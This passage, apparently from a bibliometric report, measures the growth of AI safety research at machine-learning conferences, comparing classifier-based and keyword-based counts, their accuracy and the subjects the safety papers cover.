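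Carnegie Mellon's first place also shows how this count differs from the bibliography, for which it was hard to decide whether the university's work on verification belonged. This count includes work on reliability regardless of why it was done, so ordinary computer science departments get full credit for it.

The company figures are probably too low. The database does not automatically combine parts of a company, so articles from Google Research and Google Cloud may be listed under different names. The second edition named Google first among the biggest producers, and the third ranks it seventh, probably more because of the new matching of affiliations than any change at Google. Companies also publish some research only on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them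 from the company's site.

Strauss and colleagues compared six American universities with five AI companies, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A language model identified 795 safety and reliability papers from the universities, or 13% of their generative AI papers, and 383 from the companies, or 18% of theirs. Companies therefore produced a much larger share of the safety papers among these leading generative AI institutions than in the Almanac's worldwide count. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

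Neither source gives a yearly count for universities alone, the figure a study of academic uptake most needs. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes a free dataset, updated monthly, with a safety label for every AI article in OpenAlex that has an English title or abstract. OpenAlex also records authors' institutions, so a researcher could combine the two to count universities' safety articles by year, though the count would include the classifier's errors.

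## Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences

Two studies from 2026 measured the share of machine-learning conference papers that were about AI safety in the narrow sense. Both used a language model to read the title and abstract of every main-track paper. One covers three conferences from 2019 to 2026, and the other, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers ten from 2020 to 2025. Both found that the share rose from less than 1% in 2020 to more than 6% in 2025.

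### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

The three-conference count covers 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment and other risks from the most capable AI systems. The other classes are ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities, which includes everything else. Most work on robust image classifiers goes in the reliability class, so this count's definition of safety is much narrower than Georgetown's.

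| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, because the total number of papers rose 4.4-fold and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

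The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, had not yet taken place. It runs from December 6 to 13, according to NeurIPS (2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 main-track papers accepted from 21,575 submissions.

The 2019 total includes NeurIPS but the 2026 total does not, so comparing them understates the conferences' growth. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 1,427 accepted NeurIPS papers for 2019, which leaves 1,274 for ICLR and ICML. Those two conferences grew 9.4-fold by 2026, not 4.4-fold. The safety share is less affected because the compilers found similar shares at all three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as in 2025 and 8.3% of them are about safety, the three conferences will have about 1,440 safety papers that year.

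The 25-fold rise in share also depends heavily on the count of nine papers in 2019. If the model had found 15 that year, the share would have risen only 15-fold. Measured from 2020, when there were 26 safety papers, the share rose 12-fold, which is still very fast and is a better figure to quote.

The compilers revised their instructions to the model until the labels seemed fair, and they published its reasoning for every paper, but they report no test against human labels. False positives are still unlikely to explain most of the growth. Even if all nine safety labels from 2019 were wrong, the false-positive rate that year was only 0.33%. At the same rate, about 37 of the 999 safety labels in 2026 would be wrong. The rate could have risen, because many more abstracts now describe language models with words such as "harmful" and "aligned", but it would have had to rise more than tenfold to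 account for most of the growth. The model may also have missed safety papers in any year, and the early results can't be used to estimate how many.

A larger difficulty is that the definition depends on highly capable systems, which barely existed in 2019. If a university group spent years attacking image classifiers and switched to chatbots in 2023, its early papers would normally be classed as reliability and its later ones as safety, even if its methods hardly changed. Some of the growth must come from groups like this, and the count does not separate them from newcomers. These groups have taken up problems that matter for safety, but their departments have not necessarily hired anyone new or started a new line of research.

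### Papers from outside the funded safety community

The compilers also looked for ties between the safety papers and AI safety organizations or funders by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on their own list. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed tie.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text (16%) had one. The number of papers with ties increased 30-fold, while the number without them increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804. On these figures, most of the growth came from outside the community that specialized funders and organizations support.

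The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 81%. Even the bottom of that range is well above 16%, so chance alone probably does not explain the decline.

The count's other totals make the timing harder to judge. Without the papers from 2019 and 2026, the total of 600 falls to about 445 tied papers for 2020 to 2025, a third of that period's safety papers. Yet the compilers call the decline slight and say that the number of tied papers grew every year. If so, 2024 and 2025 had fewer than 150 tied papers each, and more than 70% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2023 must have had a tie, which seems high. The total of 600 may include looser connections than the yearly figures do, such as a single co-author from a company.

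The list of organizations is also incomplete. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Missing organizations, especially new ones, are a more serious problem. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding for safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation entered the field. A list drawn mainly from older safety organizations would make recent papers look more independent than they are.

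Some of the funded community's influence on authors can't be seen in their papers. A professor who learned the subject on a safety fellowship and now works on a general university grant counts as an outsider, as does a student whose supervisor entered the field because of a workshop that a safety funder paid for. The figures are good evidence that many authors no longer need a direct tie to publish safety research, but weak evidence that the funded community had little influence on their choice of subject.

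The figures also don't separate universities from other organizations. The compilers assigned each tied paper to the organization that seemed to have led it. The top three were MATS, a fellowship program for new safety researchers, with 48 papers; Mila, an AI institute in Montreal with close university links, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. Mila's papers count as tied although they are academic research. A paper from an unlisted large technology company counts as untied even if no university was involved.

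The ranking depends on how the compilers assigned credit. They credited a company with leading a paper only if its authors led it, but they were more lenient with other organizations, which favored Mila. Counting every paper with at least one author from an organization puts Google DeepMind first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

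The compilers conclude that funders should now focus on improving existing researchers' work, including its relevance, and not only on adding researchers. Whether that follows depends on how useful the untied papers are. The compilers rated how central safety was to every safety paper on a seven-point scale, so they could compare tied and untied papers on that measure. They did not try to score relevance to catastrophic risk, because they found that language models judged it poorly and people judged it inconsistently.

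### Ten conferences and two stages of classification

Silva and Oduro collected papers from four general AI and machine-learning conferences, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, leaving 69,290. The ethics conferences account for only 2.5% of the papers, but they are the main venues for research on fairness and auditing.

In the first stage, a DeepSeek model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It had instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. This left 3,172 candidates for safety and 5,202 for ethics. In the second stage, a newer version of the model reread the candidates using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of difficult cases. It rated each paper's safety or ethics concern as a side note, a goal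 equal to others, or the main goal, but could not move a paper to another class. Silva and Oduro kept only papers in the top two groups. That removed almost a third of the safety candidates and about a fifth of the ethics ones, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of papers to Gemma 4, a model from Google, with the same prompts. Agreement between two raters can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who reject nearly every paper will usually agree, even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

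κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In the first stage, the DeepSeek model kept 12.1% of papers and Gemma would have kept 12.5%. If each chose at random at those rates, both would keep a paper 1.5% of the time and both would reject it 76.9% of the time, so they would agree 78.4% of the time by chance. The models agreed on 98% of papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.91. The published kappa is 0.89 because the 98% is rounded.

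The models agreed much less about which candidates to confirm in the second stage. Agreement was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). These figures imply that Gemma would have confirmed about nine in ten candidates, compared with 77% for the DeepSeek model. Silva and Oduro still call this their weakest label, although they note that kappa falls sharply when one answer dominates and report 0.79 on a measure less sensitive to that imbalance.

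One of the two authors then reviewed all 131 disagreements between the models on the labels that mattered for the findings, and sided with the DeepSeek models in 96. The reviewer sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 disagreements about whether to confirm a candidate, but in only 12 of 30 about the first-stage screen. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept papers that the reviewer would have rejected, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. The second stage can correct errors of this kind.

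These checks are better than those for most counts of safety papers, but they have gaps. Gemma received the same prompts, so the comparison tests how consistently models apply the definitions, not whether the definitions are sensible. A single reviewer, who was also an author, looked only at disagreements, so nobody checked for papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

The check on missed papers is particularly weak. The first stage rejected almost 61,000 papers, and the sample used to check it included only 200 of them. Even if the check found no errors among those 200, the error rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean around 900 missed safety and ethics papers.

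### How much the second stage affects growth

The number of confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The 38-fold increase in the count combines a 2.9-fold increase in accepted papers with a 13-fold increase in safety's share.

Silva and Oduro tested whether this trend depended on their lenient first stage. They concluded that it did not, because the share of confirmed papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share of candidates in every year. This supports the increase in percentage points but not the 13-fold figure, because a constant gap has a much larger proportional effect when the share is small. The gap for safety averages about 1.4 points across all years. Adding it to the confirmed shares puts candidates at about 1.9% of papers in 2020 and 7.8% in 2025, which is only about a fourfold rise.

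The second stage therefore removed around three-quarters of the safety candidates in 2020 but fewer than a fifth in 2025. This difference is to be expected, because when few safety papers exist, most candidates that pass a lenient screen will be doubtful. The reviewer's judgments also support the second stage. The 13-fold figure is probably closer to the truth than the fourfold one, but it relies on the label on which the two models agreed least.

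### The jump in 2024 and the overtaking of ethics

In both studies, the largest proportional increase in the share after 2020 came between 2023 and 2024, when it rose from 1.5% to 4.2% at the three conferences and from 1.5% to 4.0% at the ten. At the three conferences, the share has since risen by about two percentage points a year, so its proportional growth rate has fallen from 172% in 2024 to 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

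Submission deadlines help explain the timing of the increase. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Authors had already submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 by then, and those aiming for ICML 2023 had about two months left. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had most of a year to respond. A turning point in late 2022 or early 2023 would therefore show up mainly in 2024, so the timing fits the usual account of slow growth until about 2022 and much faster growth afterwards.

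Safety also overtook ethics across the ten conferences in 2025, with 1,282 papers (6.4%) against 1,213 (6.0%). Classification errors could reverse that 69-paper lead. At the seven conferences that do not specialize in ethics, the lead was much larger, at 1,255 papers to 836. Privacy research makes up more than a fifth of the ethics class, and without it safety's overall lead would have been much larger.

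Ethics papers almost quadrupled in number, from 318 to 1,213, and remained roughly 5% to 7% of the total throughout. The share of them published at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. Safety grew much faster than ethics at the same general conferences, and only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences.

### What the safety papers study

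Both studies sorted safety papers by subject:

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
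| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Other | 166 (7.1%) | 209 (9.6%) |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. Control research is about how to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned.

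At the ten conferences, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of safety papers. Control, deception, dangerous-capability tests and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. At the three conferences, the shares are 60% and 4.3%.

The popular safety subjects are close to ordinary machine-learning research. A university group can study the inner workings of a freely available model, attack it or retrain it, then report a score on a standard benchmark. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. It is harder to publish a main-track paper on a control protocol for a model that may be secretly working against its operators, because this work has fewer accepted benchmarks and companies own the most relevant models.

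The mix of safety topics has also changed. Papers on interpretability and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal decision-makers, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The number of agent foundations papers held roughly steady, at 6 in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, though Silva and Oduro say that the subject almost disappeared.

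### Criticism of the narrow scope

Silva and Oduro test whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers continue this habit when they call some harms catastrophes and others bias.

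11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The figure was about the same in 2020–2022 as in 2023–2025. About 1% of safety papers study people, and 0.4% include an audit of a system. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black or African-diaspora communities.

Part of this result comes from the classification rules, which place most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures they consider independent of the class labels. One is how often safety papers mention race, but the rules had already excluded most papers likely to do so, so this measure is not really independent. The vocabulary of the abstracts is a better test. Of 254 papers focused on race, in either class, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Where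 the papers were published is also informative, since 55% of the 254 papers appeared at the three small ethics conferences.

Defenders of a narrow scope could answer that this is a division of labor. The same conferences published 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, so others may still study the harms that safety researchers leave out. A field also needs limits for its name to mean anything. Silva and Oduro themselves put reliability in a separate class so that general improvements to models would not count as safety. Defenders could add that interpretability and alignment training may help prevent many harms not mentioned in abstracts, and that a catastrophe threatening everyone would also threaten Black people.

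The division of labor is least convincing where safety methods cause the harm. Silva and Oduro cite papers, framed as ethics work, showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers who design a filter would normally be expected to study its side effects, however narrowly they define their field. The division also works badly if funding and company policy favor only one side. Most company safety frameworks set no thresholds for discrimination, although those of Nvidia and Cohere cover it.

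Their second criticism is that safety research barely addresses the catastrophes that justify it. The figure of 1.3% exaggerates the gap, because each paper is counted under only one main subject. A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a pathogen would probably count as red-teaming, not biorisk. Companies also publish dangerous-capability tests in reports on their own models, other work appears only at workshops, and some findings about weapons are too risky to publish. Even so, only 2 of the 69,290 papers were mainly about control and only 1 about biorisk. Universities have much more readily taken up the parts of AI safety that fit existing machine-learning research.

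### How far the two studies confirm each other

The totals are remarkably close:

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.71%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.49%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.53%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.49%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.15%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.00%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.07%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.36%) |

From 2020 to 2025 the share rose 8.6-fold in one study and 13-fold in the ten-conference study. Most of the difference comes from the very small number of safety papers in 2020. With 15 more that year, the ten-conference study would have shown a ninefold rise.

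The studies are not independent, however. All three conferences are among the ten and supply 59% of the ten-conference study's papers, so the studies share much of their evidence. They also appear to use the same classification scheme. Each has four classes with nearly identical names, including "frontier & misalignment" for safety and a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. All 17 subjects in the three-conference count are among the 19 in the other study, and both studies used DeepSeek models of the same generation. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their subjects from published research agendas, and they do not cite the three-conference count. One scheme may derive from the other, or both from a common source.

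If the definition misclassifies a certain kind of paper, both studies will misclassify it. Similar models may also make the same errors. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on the exact prompt, the second stage or which conferences are included. It is much weaker evidence that another reasonable definition would give the same result. When Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used keywords and a broader definition, the labels matched well on ethics but poorly on safety. *Brainrot*, which also used a different scheme, found much slower growth in safety's share.

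Two studies can also reach similar totals by counting different papers. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about interpretability and understanding models. The extra conferences might explain some of this, but the two studies probably labeled different papers as safety in the early years, despite their similar totals. The labels for the three-conference count are public, and Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs once a venue accepts their paper. Anyone could then match the two lists by title to see how many papers appear on both.

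## How accurate a list of safety keywords is

The easiest way to count papers on a subject is to search their titles and abstracts for keywords. Roytburg and Miller did this in their study of how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including some workshop papers and demos, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each matching paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

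Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint includes the keywords, a test of them and the number of papers left after each step, which is enough to check how well the search worked. The version they published in July 2026 omits all three but links to the code and data.

### Words with several meanings

Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers reviewed the lists. The preprint lists only about 80 keywords for each field, so the full totals may include spelling variants or terms it omits.

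Some of the safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", rarely appear in other research. Others are common elsewhere:

| Keyword | Meaning in safety research | Common meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Looking for dangerous behavior | Measuring any model's accuracy |
| Validation | Checking that a system is safe to use | Tuning a model on data set aside for the purpose |
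| Human feedback | People's judgments used to align a model | Any ratings from users |
| Out-of-distribution | Inputs on which a system may fail dangerously | A routine test of how well a method generalizes |
| Phase transitions | Sudden jumps in a model's abilities | Changes of state in physics |
| Model organism | A model made to misbehave so that researchers can study it | A fruit fly or a mouse |

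"Testing" and "validation" are especially risky keywords because researchers test and validate almost every machine-learning model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) left "evaluation" out of its keyword analysis of citations because the word would have matched any paper that discussed its evaluation results.

Silva and Oduro chose a language model over keywords for their ten-conference study because "alignment" can refer to images and "bias" to statistics. Roytburg and Miller's printed list includes neither word on its own, but uses longer phrases such as "AI alignment research" and "gender bias". These phrases are more precise but miss some relevant papers. For example, a search for "AI alignment research" would not match an abstract about "aligning language models with human values".

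The keywords also determined whether the final analysis counted a paper as safety or ethics. A paper that matched only one list was "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and one that matched both was "mixed". A study of gender bias that mentioned "testing" would count as mixed, even if the language model had correctly classified it as ethics. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609 were mixed.

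### The test on 225 papers

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers. The safety keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers (68 of 75), and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model.

The 90.7% recall estimate is probably too high. The safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, and a survey's terms tend to fit the papers it cites. Safety papers that no survey has covered are more likely to use other words. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 82% to 95%.

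A 41.3% false-positive rate would make the keywords almost useless on their own. If 30 of a conference's 1,000 papers were about safety, the search would find 27 of them, along with about 400 of the other 970, so its precision would be only 6%. Precision was much higher in the test because a third of the test papers were about safety.

### Why the two false-positive rates disagree

The full search produced far fewer false positives than the test suggests. These are the numbers of papers at each step:

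| Source | Papers searched | Matched a keyword | Passed the language model | Share of matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| FAccT (ethics) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
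| AIES (ethics) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| SaTML (security and trust) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,746 | 6,442 | 55% |

The preprint gives 11,831 keyword matches in total, but its rows add up to 11,746. The difference of 85 papers is too small to affect any of the conclusions.

The language model rejected 5,304 of the 11,746 matches. If the 6,442 papers it kept were the only relevant ones, the keywords wrongly matched 5.5% of the 95,887 unrelated papers. Using the printed total instead gives 5.6%. Relevant papers that the keywords missed would barely change this rate. It covers both lists together, so the rate for the safety list alone should be no higher.

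The language model may have kept some unrelated papers, which would make 5.5% too low, but this cannot explain the gap. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, where only 12.8% of papers matched any keyword. Even if all those matches were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 13%. In a random sample of 75 NeurIPS papers, about 10 should have matched a keyword from either list, but a rate of 41.3% means that 31 matched a safety keyword, which is far too many to be chance.

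The test may have counted the 75 ethics papers as negatives too, since 62 of 150 is also 41.3%. But in the final dataset, only 17% of the papers that matched an ethics keyword also matched a safety keyword. At that rate, about 13 of the ethics papers and 10 of the unrelated ones would have matched, which is 15% of the 150 rather than 41.3%.

The most likely explanation is that the test and the full search used different keywords or matching rules. For example, dropping "testing" and "validation" before the full search could have removed many false positives. The rules may also have varied between conferences. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML publish similar research, and 5% to 7% of papers at each passed both steps, but the share that matched a keyword was 12.8% at NeurIPS and under 6% at the other two. The language model also rejected only 11 of ICLR's 613 matches, which is surprisingly few for a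 list that includes "validation" and "out-of-distribution". Rerunning the released code could probably settle this.

The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, accounts for about three-quarters of the rejected matches, possibly in part because researchers in that field often build programs to detect hate speech or misinformation, and both terms are on the ethics list. The language model was instructed to reject papers that merely applied AI to a problem in another field, so it would have rejected many papers on such programs.

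The language model's decisions seem to have been accurate. Two people checked 120 of them and agreed with the model on 109 and 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but the checkers agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be plain agreement with no correction for chance. If about 60% of the sampled papers had passed the filter, kappa would be roughly 0.85, which is still high. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so this check could not find papers that the keywords had missed.

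### The same papers under a narrower definition

Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers by title with papers in their own study and compared the labels:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
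| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers but on only 27.3% of the safety papers. Even 27.3% overstates the agreement, because it comes from Silva and Oduro's lenient first stage.

Much of the disagreement over safety is about definitions. The 31.0% in the reliability class are papers on subjects such as robustness and uncertainty. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety in their instructions, while Silva and Oduro put most of it in a separate class, so the different labels may not come from misreading the papers.

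The 32.1% in general machine learning look more like errors caused by words with more than one meaning. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety terms in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. In this method, a program learns from recorded data and avoids actions that the data do not cover well, often just to get better results.

Even in this group, some papers probably reflect a different definition of AI safety rather than a vocabulary error. A language model instructed to look beyond keywords had accepted all of them. Safe exploration, which means learning without taking dangerous actions, was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found that safe reinforcement learning was one of the field's four main clusters. The true share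 of vocabulary errors is therefore likely below 32.1%.

About 68% of the 1,882 papers on the list concern AI safety in the broad sense, which includes reliability and bias, but only about 27% concern it in the narrow sense. A count of narrow safety papers based on the list would therefore be very misleading, even though human checkers agreed with more than 90% of the language model's decisions.

The ethics keywords had lower recall and more false positives than the safety keywords in the 225-paper test, yet the two studies' final labels agree much more on ethics than on safety. Both studies used "ethics" in much the same sense, and the language model could remove papers that used an ethics term in an unrelated way. It could not reduce the disagreement on safety, because its instructions contained the broader definition of safety.

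The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many narrow safety papers the keyword study missed. Silva and Oduro's first stage found 3,172 safety candidates, and the percentages in the table imply that about 680 of them were among the matched papers. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which probably included about 670 of the candidates. The keyword study therefore includes about 27% of the remaining 2,500 and misses about 73%.

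This estimate is crude. Many of the first-stage candidates were doubtful, some of the keyword study's papers had no match by title, and the language model may have removed some relevant papers that the keywords had found. Allowing for all this might double the figure, but it would still be far below 90.7%. One reason for the low figure may be that the printed list includes "jailbreaking" but not "jailbreak", and has no term for unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge).

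### Other measurements of keyword searches

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large research indexes for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about designing, training, using or retiring a system. The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They read these papers and kept 383. That means they kept between 10% and 14% of the search results, depending on how many of the 383 came from citations. The share of search results that were about safety was somewhat higher, because they also rejected safety papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI.

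Georgetown's CSET has compared keyword search directly with other methods, for AI papers in general. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested four methods on arXiv papers, which already have subject labels, and on papers from 13 leading AI conferences:

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
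| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The fields-of-study method compares a paper's text with descriptions of each subject, drawn partly from Wikipedia. The cluster method groups papers that cite each other and counts every paper in a group as AI if most of them seem to be. The classifier had an advantage in this test because Schoeberl and colleagues had trained it on arXiv's labels, using data that included many of the conference papers. But the keyword search still missed half the papers at the leading AI conferences, even though its 104 English terms were the best that CSET had developed.

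Among 72 million publications, the keywords found 2.5 million AI papers and the classifier found 2.7 million, but only about 1.4 million were on both lists. The choice of method also affects comparisons between countries. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 44% of the papers found by keywords and 38% of those found by the classifier.

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, got almost the same accuracy with a different list. They searched for 203 AI keywords and compared the results with a language model's reading of about 121,500 full papers. Precision was 79.4%, recall was 62.1% and the false-positive rate was 2.1%.

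A list with the same 62.1% recall and 2.1% false-positive rate would have much lower precision for safety, which is a rarer subject than AI. The language model classified 11.5% of those papers as involving AI. If safety papers made up 3% of a collection, the list's precision would be only about 48%.

### When a keyword list is good enough

A short list of unambiguous terms can give a reliable minimum count of papers. Bianchini and colleagues also counted papers that used supercomputers by searching acknowledgments for a few terms, such as "supercomputer" and "HPC" (high-performance computing). They checked this search against full papers by registered users of computing centers at two universities. The search found 70% of the relevant papers at one university and 62% at the other, with no false positives. The missed papers did not differ significantly from the others in subject, citations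 or novelty, but with only 66 of them, the check could have missed modest differences.

A similar safety list might include "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "AI safety". It would give a useful minimum count, but the papers it missed might not be typical. University groups that came to safety from robustness or security may still use the vocabulary of those fields, so the list could undercount the researchers who matter most for academic uptake.

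Keywords can also be a good first step if a person or language model reads the matches afterwards, but the list has to be broad enough to catch nearly all the relevant papers. In Roytburg and Miller's study, the language model had to read only about 11% of the papers. This saving matters less now that language models are cheap. Silva and Oduro used a language model for both steps, which cost about 81% less than running their long second-stage prompt on every paper.

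For some languages, a keyword list may be the most practical choice. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended keywords for Chinese text because their classifier worked only in English. They had not tested the Chinese list and advised checking its results by hand. Many language models now work well in Chinese, so this reason for using keywords is weaker than it was in 2023.

A keyword list can also show a broad trend without identifying every paper correctly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* found similar trends with several versions of its search, but warned readers to treat the exact numbers with caution. Trying several lists is a sensible check, but they could all be wrong in the same direction if researchers' vocabulary changes over time.

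## How a keyword count can show growth that did not happen

A flawed keyword search can still measure growth if its flaws stay the same from year to year, but they often change. The AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is a good case study because it has published a keyword count of conference papers for every year since 2019.

### The AI Index count of responsible AI papers

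The *Responsible AI* chapter of the 2025 edition (Reuel, 2025) reported 992 papers on responsible AI in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. The following year's chapter (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported 1,521 for 2025, a further rise of 19%. The papers come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. "Responsible AI" is close to AI safety in the broad sense, with privacy added.

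According to the appendix to the 2025 edition, the AI Index team collected papers that contained any of about 60 terms, and people then checked whether each paper belonged in its category. A paper could belong to several categories, so the category counts add up to more than the total.

| Category | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
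| Fairness and bias | 57 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Security and safety | 162 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| All papers, each counted once | 329 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

Most of this growth came from the conferences getting bigger. The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by 35% from 2023 to 2024, faster than the number of responsible AI papers. From 2019 to 2025, accepted papers at those three conferences rose 4.5-fold, while responsible AI papers at all six conferences rose 4.6-fold. Stanford HAI describes responsible AI's share of papers at the general conferences as flat since 2019. In 2025 that share fell at five of the six conferences, even though the number of responsible AI papers went up.

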